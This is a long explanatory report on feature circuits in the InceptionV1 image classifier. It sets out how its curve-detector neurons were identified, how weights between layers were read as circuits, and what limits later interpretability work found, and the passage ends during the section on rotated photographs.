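# Feature Circuits in Neural Networks: The Curve Detectors of InceptionV1

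## Background: convolutional networks, InceptionV1 and the idea of a feature

A feature circuit is a part of an artificial neural network that researchers interpret as a small graph. The nodes are features, which are quantities the network computes from its input, and the edges are the weights that connect them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the term in this sense in *Zoom In* (2020), while studying InceptionV1, an image classifier that a team based mostly at Google had built in 2014. The standard example is a family of ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different orientation.

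InceptionV1's curve detectors formed without an engineer designing them, as the network learned to distinguish a thousand kinds of object. In 2020, many researchers still doubted that neurons beyond the first layer had any meaning a person could name.

### Neurons, weights and convolution

A neuron in such a network is a short calculation. It takes a list of numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces any negative total with zero:

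$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when $a$ is well above zero. Inputs with positive weights excite the neuron, and inputs with negative weights inhibit it. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The designers choose this layout, but training sets the weights and biases. During training, a program runs a labelled photograph through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct label, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for the whole collection of photographs.

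In a convolutional network, the weights of a neuron form a small grid, the kernel, and the network applies the same kernel at every position of the image. For example, a 3×3 kernel might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. In a greyscale image where black is 0 and white is 1, this kernel gives a total of 0 on an evenly coloured patch, because the products cancel. If the left column of the patch is black and the rest is white, the total is 3. The mirror image of that patch gives −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The kernel therefore detects vertical edges with the light side on the right, and applying it across the whole image produces a map of those edges. Researchers usually count all the shifted copies of one kernel as a single neuron, and the rest of this report does the same.

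Deeper layers work the same way, except that their input is a stack of maps, one for each neuron in the previous layer. A deeper neuron has a separate grid of weights for each map. If the kernel is 5×5, each earlier neuron connects to each later neuron through 25 weights, one for each relative position.

The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the image that can affect its activation at a given position. It widens with depth, because a kernel in the second layer spans several positions that each cover a patch of pixels. Strided convolutions and max pooling widen it faster. A kernel with a stride of 2 moves two positions at a time, which halves the resolution of the map. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, usually also with a stride of 2.

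### InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet, also the team's name in that year's ImageNet competition. The competition supplied about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the entry's five best guesses. The team's winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image and had an error of 6.67%. A single network using one crop had an error of 10.07%.

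What attracted interpretability researchers later was the size. Distill, the online journal that published the first circuits articles, put the network at around 10,000 unique neurons in 2020, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one. The part that matters most for curves lies near the input:

| Layer | Largest kernel | Grid of positions | Neurons | Widest receptive field | Typical neurons |
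|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7, stride 2 | 112×112 | 64 | 7 pixels | edges, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 | 11 pixels | edges with either side light |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 | 19 pixels | lines, tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 5×5 | 28×28 | 256 | 59 pixels | early curves, small circles |
| mixed3b | 5×5 | 28×28 | 480 | 91 pixels | curves, spirals, object boundaries |
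| mixed4a | 5×5 | 14×14 | 512 | 171 pixels | complex shapes, 3D geometry |

The receptive fields can be calculated from the kernel sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list, including those of the max pooling before conv2d1, mixed3a and mixed4a. The receptive field of a neuron in mixed3b covers at most about two fifths of the full image's 224-pixel width.

The nine layers whose names begin with "mixed" are Inception modules. Each splits into four parallel branches. Three apply 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 kernels respectively, and the fourth does max pooling followed by a 1×1 kernel. The module then stacks the four sets of maps into one output. This design was meant to process an image at several scales at once, although Szegedy and colleagues said they chose these kernel sizes for convenience.

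Large kernels need many weights, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches first use a layer of 1×1 kernels to reduce the number of input maps. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch reduces 256 incoming maps to 32, then computes its 96 neurons from those. This takes about 85,000 weights, compared with 614,400 for direct 5×5 connections from all 256 maps.

Related features in InceptionV1 tend to cluster in the same branch of a layer. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found all 30 curve-related neurons of mixed3b in the 5×5 branch, which holds a fifth of the layer's neurons. If features were placed in branches at random, the probability of this would be below one in $10^{20}$. Kernel size can't fully explain the clustering. A larger kernel gives a curve more room, but the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, one layer earlier, has colour detectors and no curves. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization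 in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, gives examples of similar clustering in mixed4a through mixed4e.

Researchers refer to a neuron by its layer and its number in that layer. For example, the curve detector 3b:379 is neuron 379 in layer mixed3b.

### Features, directions and feature visualization

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, which means any rule that turns an image into one number. The features of interest are those that a network itself computes, and these are usefully described as directions, or linear combinations of the neurons in one layer. If the activations of a layer are $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, then a direction is a list of coefficients $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, and the value of the feature is $v_1a_1 + \cdots + v_na_n$. A single neuron is the simplest case, with one coefficient equal to 1 and all others 0. Olah and colleagues call a feature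 *meaningful* if it genuinely responds to a property that can be put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear.

This definition doesn't establish that single neurons are the right directions to look at, and the early evidence was mixed. Szegedy and a different set of co-authors reported in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found in 2017 that neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that, in their experience, random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

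To find out what a neuron responds to, one can search a large set of photographs for those that make it fire most. This has a weakness. If the neuron fires at photographs of dogs on grass, the photographs alone don't tell whether the dog or the grass is responsible. Feature visualization gets around this by building an image from scratch. It begins with random noise $x$. Because the activation $a$ is a differentiable function of the pixels, a program can work out how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower it, and then adjust all the pixels at once:

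$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a refinement of this rule and ran 2,560 steps for each image. Everything in the final picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the picture is evidence of what causes the neuron to fire.

In its plain form, the method fails because the optimization fills the image with fine, meaningless speckle that strongly excites the neuron but never occurs in photographs. To suppress the speckle, the three researchers shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees at every step, so that only patterns that could survive small disturbances kept growing. They also changed the coordinates in which the program took its steps, which held back fine-grained patterns further. These choices make the images easier to recognise,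 but the more heavily one constrains the images, the harder it is to tell which parts come from the network, and so how far to trust the pictures.

A single optimized image can also mislead. For neuron 143 in mixed4a, the method first produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested a detector for the tops of dog heads. When the researchers optimized several images at once and penalised similarity between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all of them showed fur. One photograph that made the neuron fire was of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

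### The dispute before 2020

That spoon is one example of a wider disagreement, though hardly anyone contested the first layer. Networks trained on natural images reliably develop Gabor filters there, which are kernels with a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the border. Each filter responds to edges or stripes of one orientation and width, and neurons in the primary visual cortex of mammals have similar preferences. Because the first layer's inputs are pixels, anyone can check the filters by plotting their weights as a picture.

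Past the first layer, a neuron's inputs are other neurons, so plotting its weights no longer gives a readable picture. Researchers disagreed about what these later neurons detect. Textbook accounts of deep learning described a hierarchy in which edges combine into shapes and shapes into objects. Other work suggested that image classifiers rely mainly on texture and local detail. In 2017, Jo and Bengio measured how far such networks pick up surface statistics. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and a year later Brendel and Bethge showed that a model restricted to small local patches does surprisingly well on the same task. On this view, a "dog head neuron" could be a fur detector that fires at dog heads because they have fur.

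Other sceptics focused on individual neurons. Morcos and colleagues questioned in 2018 how much single directions matter to a network's performance, and Donnelly and Roegiest re-examined a much-publicised "sentiment neuron" in a language model. Olah and colleagues, who disagreed with the sceptics, thought the debate lacked the vocabulary to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that correlates with an object. This was partly why they chose to study curve detectors, which fall between edge filters, which were widely accepted, and ear or face detectors, which many people doubted.

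Some earlier evidence on curvature came from neuroscience. Many neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system, respond when an object's outline has a certain curvature at a certain place, such as a sharp point at the upper left. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) used the methods of physiology to test whether similar units arise in an image classifier that nobody had designed or trained to have them. They studied AlexNet, InceptionV1's 2012 predecessor in the same competition. AlexNet has over 1.5 million units, but only 22,096 if copies of the same unit at different positions count as one.

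The stimuli came from an earlier experiment on 109 V4 neurons: 51 simple closed shapes, each at up to eight rotations, which makes 362 images. Here they were plain white shapes on black, with no fur or other texture to respond to. For each unit the researchers then fitted a model with a preferred curvature $\mu_c$ and a preferred angular position $\mu_a$ on the outline:

$$R_i = k\,\max_j\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(c_{ij}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(a_{ij}-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\right]$$

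$R_i$ is the predicted response to shape $i$, and $c_{ij}$ and $a_{ij}$ are the curvature and position of the $j$-th piece of its outline. The widths $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ set how selective the unit is, and $k$ sets the scale. Because of the maximum, only the best-matching piece of the outline affects the response.

Many units fitted well. One in the second layer, which responded most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left, reached a correlation of 0.78 between its predicted and actual responses. From the second layer on, the typical unit fitted somewhat better than the typical V4 neuron, but after the researchers corrected for noise in the animal recordings, the typical V4 neuron fitted better. The good fits depended on training, because in a copy of AlexNet with random weights only 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none came near the best units of the trained network.

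A V4 neuron also keeps its preference for a shape when the shape moves within its receptive field, and the early layers did badly on this test. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the second-layer unit still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, but to a different selection of shapes. Only the four deepest layers matched or came close to the typical invariance of 39 V4 neurons from a second data set. The best unit overall was in the next-to-last layer, with a correlation of 0.77 and an invariance score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

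The strength of this evidence varies by layer. In the second layer, photographs of textured cloth activated the most V4-like units as strongly as object outlines did. Units in the third to fifth layers more often responded to actual boundaries, such as the rounded underside of a dog's paw. In the last layer, the best photograph produced a response more than eight times as strong as the best plain shape did, so curvature could account for only part of what those units detect. The results are hard to reconcile with a purely texture-based account, but they rest entirely on responses to stimuli. Pospisil and colleagues wrote that they were only beginning to understand which properties of the weights produce this kind of tuning.

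## The 2020 definition: a circuit as a weighted graph of features

Pospisil and colleagues relied on responses, but in March 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed reading the weights as well, including those between layers far from the pixels. A weight between two hidden neurons can't be interpreted until someone knows what both neurons respond to. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared this to reading a program whose variables have names like "is_curve" but no visible definitions. Researchers therefore have to understand the neurons first, then the weights that connect them. By Olah's count, his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

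### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* rests on three claims about neural networks in general:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

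Olah and colleagues described all three claims as speculative. They modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong version of a belief even if it might turn out to be wrong. They also meant the claims partly as advice about how to study networks, so calling features the "fundamental unit" is partly a choice about what to examine.

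The evidence was weakest for universality. Olah and colleagues had seen similar curve detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These networks also had high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse patterns on the other. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons in different networks can respond to mostly the same photographs but detect different things, such as fur and dog bodies. To settle the matter, researchers would have to characterise the same features in several networks and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Circuits research could continue if universality proved false, but its results would then apply to one network at a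 time.

### Nodes, edges and weights

*Zoom In* defines a circuit in its glossary as a subgraph of a neural network. Each node is a neuron or a direction. Nodes in adjacent layers are joined by an edge, whose weight is the network's weight between the two neurons. These weights are learned during training, and anyone with a copy of the network can look them up without running it on any images. Many of the circuits the team studied had fewer than a dozen features, though the definition sets no upper limit.

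Directions need a small calculation, because the network stores weights only between neurons. Let $W$ be the table of weights between two layers, with a row for each earlier neuron and a column for each later one. If $n_1$ lists the coefficients of the earlier direction and $n_2$ those of the later direction, the weight of the edge is

$$n_1 W n_2^{T}$$

where the $T$ turns $n_2$ from a row into a column. In an invented example with three earlier neurons and two later ones, let

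$$n_1 = (0.8,\; 0.6,\; 0), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.2 \\ 1.0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad n_2 = (0.6,\; 0.8)$$

Multiplying $n_1$ by $W$ gives $(1.0, -0.16)$. These are the amounts that the two later neurons receive when the three earlier ones fire at 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Combining them with the coefficients in $n_2$ gives the edge:

$$0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times (-0.16) = 0.472$$

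The earlier direction thus excites the later one, even though one of the weights involved is negative. If $n_1$ is $(0, 1, 0)$ and $n_2$ is $(1, 0)$, each direction is a single neuron, and the formula gives the matching entry of the table, 1.0. The edge weight also depends on the lengths of the directions, which are both 1 in the example. Doubling $n_1$ would double the edge weight.

The value 0.472 holds only before the ReLU. If the biases are zero, the ReLU changes the second neuron's total from −0.16 to 0, and the later direction's value becomes 0.6. Single neurons don't have this problem, because the edges into a neuron add up to one total and the ReLU acts once, on that total.

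### Why a convolutional edge is a grid

In a convolutional network, the edge between two neurons is a grid of weights rather than a single number, because the earlier neuron's effect depends on where it fires. For example, a wheel should count as evidence for a car if it is below the centre of the car detector's receptive field, but not if it is above. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, earlier neuron and later neuron. Fixing the two neurons gives the grid. If the features are directions rather than individual neurons, computing $n_1 W n_2^T$ separately at each position gives the grid.

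The curve detectors bring a further complication. Their branch of mixed3b begins with a bottleneck of 32 neurons, the 1×1 convolution, so strictly speaking, a neuron in mixed3a and a curve detector in mixed3b aren't in adjacent layers. To get one grid between them, Olah and colleagues multiplied out the two sets of weights. Write $R_{ij}$ for the 1×1 weight from neuron $i$ in mixed3a to bottleneck neuron $j$, and $K_{jk}(r,c)$ for the weight from there to neuron $k$ in mixed3b at row $r$ and column $c$ of the kernel. The combined grid is

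$$E_{ik}(r,c) = \sum_{j=1}^{32} R_{ij}\,K_{jk}(r,c)$$

For all 256 inputs and 96 outputs of the branch, this gives 24,576 grids. Their entries aren't independent, since they all derive from a much smaller set of stored weights. The grids are worth computing because bottleneck neurons hold so much compressed information that many respond to several unrelated things. According to *Visualizing Weights*, it is often more helpful to skip these neurons and look at the wider layer before them.

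The multiplication leaves out the ReLU on each bottleneck neuron, so the combined weight is an approximation whose accuracy depends on what else is active. Suppose an earlier neuron has weights of 0.5 and −1 to two bottleneck neurons, which in turn have weights of 0.4 and 0.3 to a later neuron. The combined weight is $0.5 \times 0.4 - 1 \times 0.3 = -0.1$, so the earlier neuron seems to inhibit the later one. But if the earlier neuron fires alone with activation 1 and the biases are zero, the second bottleneck neuron receives a total input of −1 and stays at 0. Only the excitatory path remains, and the actual effect is +0.2. The combined weight of −0.1 would be correct if other inputs kept both bottleneck neurons above zero throughout.

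### From early curves to full curves

The first connection that Olah and colleagues examined this way runs from the early curve detectors of mixed3a to the full curve detectors of mixed3b. Early curve detectors also respond to curves at a preferred orientation, but less selectively. When an early and a full detector prefer the same orientation, the 5×5 grid between them has strong positive weights that trace a curve. The weights around that curve are small and negative, or zero.

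At each point along a long arc, there is a shorter curve that runs in nearly the same direction. Olah and colleagues call these "tangent curves", and the positive weights mark the positions where they should appear. On the 28×28 grid of mixed3a, neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart in the input image, so the centres of the outermost cells in a 5×5 kernel are 32 pixels apart. Each early detector's receptive field is wider than that, so the fields overlap heavily.

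An early detector with the opposite orientation, whose preferred curve bends the other way, has negative weights all along the arc. The grids change gradually between these extremes. If the early detector's orientation is close but not identical to the full detector's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that better matches the early detector's orientation. The pattern also rotates from one member of the curve family to the next.

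A toy version makes the arithmetic visible. The following grid is invented, with row 1 at the top, and the later neuron has a bias of −3:

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Row 2 | −0.25 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.25 |
| Row 3 | +1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +1 |
| Row 4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Row 5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

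If the early detector fires with activation 1 only at the five cells of the arch, the total is $5 - 3 = 2$, and the later neuron fires. If it fires along the whole of row 2, three cells contribute +1 each and the two ends contribute −0.25 each. The total is $3 - 0.5 - 3 = -0.5$, so the output is 0.

The negative weights matter more when many cells are active. If the early detector fires at all 25 positions, as it might on a texture made of small curves, the five positive weights add 5 and the other twenty subtract 5. These cancel, and the bias brings the total to −3. A neuron with these weights responds to a single arch with nothing similar around it, but not to a uniform texture. This is relevant to the older dispute about whether neurons past the first layer detect shapes or textures, because the weights explain why the neuron would respond differently to the two.

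The real detectors have many more inputs, including line detectors. Each full curve detector has 256 multiplied-out grids leading into it, for a total of 6,400 weights. Olah and colleagues considered early curves and lines the main inputs, with "a long tail of smaller connections" to other features.

### Weights and attribution

The weights in the toy grid are the same for every image, but their contributions to the output depend on the image. If the earlier neuron has activation $a_i$ at position $i$ and the weight there is $w_i$, the product $a_i w_i$ is an attribution, the part of the later neuron's total that comes from that position in that image. For the arch, five cells have attributions of +1 and the other twenty have 0. For the straight row, three have +1 and two have −0.25. The top left cell has a weight of −0.25, but its attribution is 0 in both cases because the earlier neuron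 doesn't fire there.

This breakdown is exact across one layer, because the attributions and the bias add up to the total. Across several layers, researchers have to choose how to treat the ReLUs in between.

Attribution can explain why a neuron fired at a particular photograph of a clock. A circuit in the 2020 sense is supposed to hold for all photographs, but its weights can be misleading. A large weight does nothing if the earlier feature never fires when the later one could respond. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) recall an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. Many pairs of its features had a weight between them but were never active together over millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A diagram of the weights alone would include those connections.

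### Which weights to drop, and where to stop

The definition in *Zoom In* gives no rule for choosing a subgraph. Nearly every pair of neurons in adjacent layers has a nonzero weight, so the complete graph is far too dense to read. Researchers usually keep only the largest weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights matter, but suspect it could be a good deal, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

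Later work on language models gives a reason to doubt that a weight's size is a good guide to its importance. When a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, the weights between features have to share space too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that this produces interference weights, connections that don't help the network and may harm it. In one of their toy networks, which squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions, the interference weights overlapped in size with the useful ones, so no cutoff could separate them. The note is informal, and they asked readers to place low confidence in it.

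Turner, Wu and Batson then found the same problem in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They expanded the model into about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output raised the score of "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight could only make the predictions worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the full range of sizes.

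Ranking the weights by their estimated effect on the model's output worked much better than ranking them by size. When Turner, Wu and Batson removed the 70% with the least estimated effect, the loss, which measures prediction error, rose by only about 0.01. That still left about 99 million of the 331 million weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half helped the model on average, so even a perfect method for removing unhelpful weights would leave a dense graph.

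These results don't apply directly to InceptionV1, which is a different kind of network. But the multiplied-out grids of mixed3b are also products of weights that pass through a narrow layer of only 32 neurons, so interference could arise there for the same reason. Interference can't easily explain the arc-shaped pattern of large weights between early and full curves, but it could much more easily explain a single medium-sized weight from an unrelated feature.

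Another solution is to train a network with few edges from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They define an edge as a nonzero entry in a weight matrix, so they don't have to choose a cutoff for small weights.

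This still leaves open where the circuit ends. A curve detector takes input from earlier features and feeds later ones, and one can follow these connections back to the pixels or forward to the class labels. Gao and colleagues use a task to set the boundary. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could keep the error below a fixed level while every other node was frozen at its average activation. The circuit for closing a string had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components had 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 of which played no part in this task.

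On this approach, the extent of a circuit depends on the task and the permitted error. Olah and colleagues chose the 2020 curve circuit by the features they wanted to explain, so it has no such boundary. The sparse models are simpler but perform worse, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson cite a replication by Drori, who found that the small circuits can misrepresent what the model computes.

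Multiplying weights across layers can mislead even when every weight is kept, because it ignores the nonlinearity between the layers. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of neuron 345 in mixed3b, which detects boundaries between objects. A boundary may have fine detail on its left and a blurred background on its right, or the reverse, and the neuron takes input from high-low frequency detectors for both arrangements. Neuron 89 in conv2d2, two layers back, can strongly affect these detectors. But when the weights are multiplied, its excitatory and inhibitory effects cancel, and it appears to have almost no influence on the boundary detector. In the network, a ReLU acts on each high-low frequency detector separately, so an inhibited detector can't go below zero and cancel the one that fires.

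Voss, Cammarata and colleagues suggest measuring the strongest excitation one neuron can cause in another, or calculating the effect for a particular image. Either method describes such cases better, but the edge is then no longer a weight stored in the network.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Despite these gaps, Olah and colleagues argue that circuits are falsifiable. In 2020, interpretability researchers had no agreed way to judge results. Some wanted benchmarks, and others wanted studies of whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, where a claim has to survive tests. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and if the circuit is small enough, they can work out the prediction mathematically.

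The toy grid allows such a prediction. On the account above, the neuron's negative weights stop it from firing at a uniform texture of small curves. If all twenty of them are set to zero, the response to the arch should stay at 2, because none of those cells were active, and the response to the straight row should stay at 0. But when the early detector fires at all 25 positions, the total should rise from −3 to $5 - 3 = 2$, and the neuron should start to respond to texture. If it didn't, the account would be wrong. The prediction is less certain in a real network, because some of the weights left out of the account may also affect the response to texture.

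In his talk, Olah reported an edit of this kind to a circuit for dog heads. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers and then feed neurons that respond to both directions. When the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. This supports the claim that the detector matters specifically for that direction. It is weaker evidence about the individual weights leading into the detector, since removing a neuron disables all of them at once.

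A more demanding test is to build the circuit from its description. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a network by hand according to their account of curve detection. The network's neurons responded to synthetic curves much as InceptionV1's learned curve detectors do.

One can also predict a failure on new inputs without changing the weights. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that detects whether the list a model has to close is nested inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text, so each additional token dilutes it. They predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the rest of the network intact. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

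Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this rigour limits the scope of their claims. Even a fully tested account of the weights between two curve neurons doesn't explain why the network labels a particular photograph a beagle. They thought researchers might, with enough effort, break statements about a whole model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, but in 2020 no one had done this for any non-trivial network.

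## What the ten curve detectors respond to (2020)

An account of a circuit is reliable only if its neurons are labeled correctly. If 3b:379 detected clock faces rather than curves, the arc of positive weights leading into it would need a different explanation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for the label "curve". Three use the weights around the neurons, and four concern only what makes the neurons fire. Later in 2020 the same six researchers, with Nick Cammarata as first author, published the experiments on firing in full. They spent months studying the curve neurons, though they had expected to spend a week.

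The orientation of a curve is the direction in which it bulges. Orientations span 360 degrees because a curve turned by 180 degrees bulges the opposite way, whereas a straight line would look the same. Each of the ten neurons prefers one of these orientations and, according to Olah and colleagues, a radius of around 60 pixels.

The team suspected that people who disagree about such a label often have different claims in mind. They separated four:

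- Causality: the neurons respond to curves themselves, and not to something that usually accompanies curves.
- Generality: they respond to a wide variety of curves, with different radii, colours, brightness and textures.
- Purity: they have no second function unrelated to curves.
- Family: together, the ten neurons cover every orientation.

A neuron can satisfy some of the claims and not others. A clock detector would fire at photographs full of curves but fail on causality. A neuron that responded equally to curves and to grass could pass on causality and fail on purity.

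### Images built to excite the neurons

The team started with feature visualization, which always produced curves for these neurons. They then added a diversity term, which penalizes similarity between the images. This term had earlier shown that a neuron that seemed to detect dog heads was a fur detector. For the curve detectors, all the images still showed curves.

They took this as evidence for causality. It also bears on purity, because if a neuron responded about equally to two things, the method should produce images of both. Olah and colleagues reported that it did so for one neuron in a deeper layer, producing the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars.

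The images also showed that the curve neurons have minor preferences for opposite colours on the two sides of the curve and for short lines perpendicular to it. But the images show only what excites a neuron most. A neuron that also fired at a quarter of its maximum for something unrelated could produce exactly the same images, so the team turned to photographs.

### How 3b:379 responds to photographs

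Some of the tests needed a lot of manual work, so the team focused on one neuron, 3b:379. They measured its value before the ReLU for images from across ImageNet, which shows how close the neuron is to firing even when its output is zero. The average was about −200, and the neuron fired in about 11% of cases. Above zero, the distribution has an exponential tail, so each equal increase in activation makes the response rarer by the same factor.

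Next, the team drew random images from every level of this distribution. The strongest activations came from curves similar to the feature visualization. Weak activations came from imperfect curves, which were too flat, slightly off-orientation or otherwise flawed. Most images near zero had straight lines or no arcs, though some had curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The most negative totals came from curves that were even further off. A curve facing the wrong way therefore suppresses the neuron more than having no curve in the image.

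Sampling at every activation level avoids the common mistake of having raters judge a description only against the images that excite a neuron most. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this can't reveal whether the description fits weaker activations, or whether everything that matches the description makes the neuron fire. Gorton (2024) also sampled across levels in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, drawing her examples from ten equal intervals of activation.

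Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are pictures of clocks, so the photographs alone don't show whether the neuron is responding to curves or to clocks. To find out which part of each image was responsible, the team used attribution, which breaks down the neuron's total by input, and applied feature visualization to the result. The resulting pictures of the patterns that had affected the neuron in each photograph showed curves.

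### Eight hundred labels

For a more systematic check, Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated 3b:379. The images came in fixed numbers from successive bands of activation, each 100 units wide. He labelled an image "curve" if it had a curve of about the preferred orientation across most of its width, and "imperfect curve" if that curve had a significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc. He used "opposing curve" if the curve was more than 45 degrees off the preferred orientation, and "unrelated" if there was no curve.

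The labels matched the activations well. Strong activations came mostly from curves, and the other categories replaced them as activation fell. But taking a fixed number of images from each band makes strong activations look far more common than they are. When the team weighted each band by its true frequency, strong activations became too rare to see on the graph, and most images labeled "curve" were ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all.

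The team published no figure for recall, the share of matching curves that make the neuron fire, because they expected labelling errors to dominate it. The labels give better information about precision, the share of firings that come from matching curves, at least when the neuron fires strongly.

Even a low rate of labelling errors can make a neuron's measured recall much too low. Suppose a million image crops contain 1,000 matching curves, and the neuron fires at all of them but is silent for 890,000 of the other crops. If the labeller mistakenly sees a matching curve in 1% of those silent cases, that adds 8,900 false curves. The measured recall is then 1,000 out of 9,900, or about 10%, although the true figure is 100%. A neuron that really does miss most curves could produce the same measurement, so the labels aren't enough to tell which kind of neuron it is.

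A label can look right on one of these measures and still be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires only at pets. The label "animal" is too broad, because the neuron fires at only half of the animal images, even though every image that excites it shows an animal. The label "dog" is too narrow, because the neuron fires at every dog but a third of the images that excite it show cats.

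Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of standard to supposed object detectors in image classifiers, including units labelled as such by network dissection, an automated method. They found low hit rates and high false-alarm rates, and concluded that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Curves aren't objects, so the conclusion doesn't carry over directly. But the hit rate they would ask for is missing for 3b:379.

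Cammarata's team offered two replies. They blamed the result at least partly on labelling errors and on the rarity of clear curves in photographs. They also questioned whether frequency is the right way to weight a neuron's responses, since a neuron that barely fires has little effect on later layers. As an alternative they used the contribution to expected activation. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of activation $x$, this contribution is

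$$x\,p(x)$$

so an activation of 300 counts for ten times as much as one of 30. For an exactly exponential tail, activations above three times the average firing strength make up about 5% of all firings but supply about 20% of the total activation. Max pooling may give strong activations more weight still, since it discards the weaker ones nearby.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379. The team thought the remaining 45% came from labelling errors or from noisy images that made the neuron misfire. When they used attribution pictures to check images Cammarata hadn't labelled as curves, they found subtle curves in many of them. After hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages of curves and found it hard to tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team concluded that in these cases the neuron was better at detecting curves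 than a person.

That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. An attribution picture shows the patterns preferred by the mixed3a neurons that affected 3b:379. Because the main inputs to 3b:379 are early curves and lines, almost anything that excited it would tend to produce a curved picture. Cammarata couldn't see the activations, but he knew the hypothesis, and two of his categories referred directly to the neuron's preferred curve. A second, impartial labeller would have helped estimate the number of labelling errors. The 55% also doesn't measure recall, because curves that don't activate the neuron contribute nothing to expected activation.

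### Rotated photographs

The team next tested the claim that all ten neurons form a family. They took photographs that excited a curve detector, rotated them in steps and recorded how the whole family responded. Each neuron's response formed a bell shape around its preferred orientation. As one neuron stopped firing, the neuron for the next orientation started.

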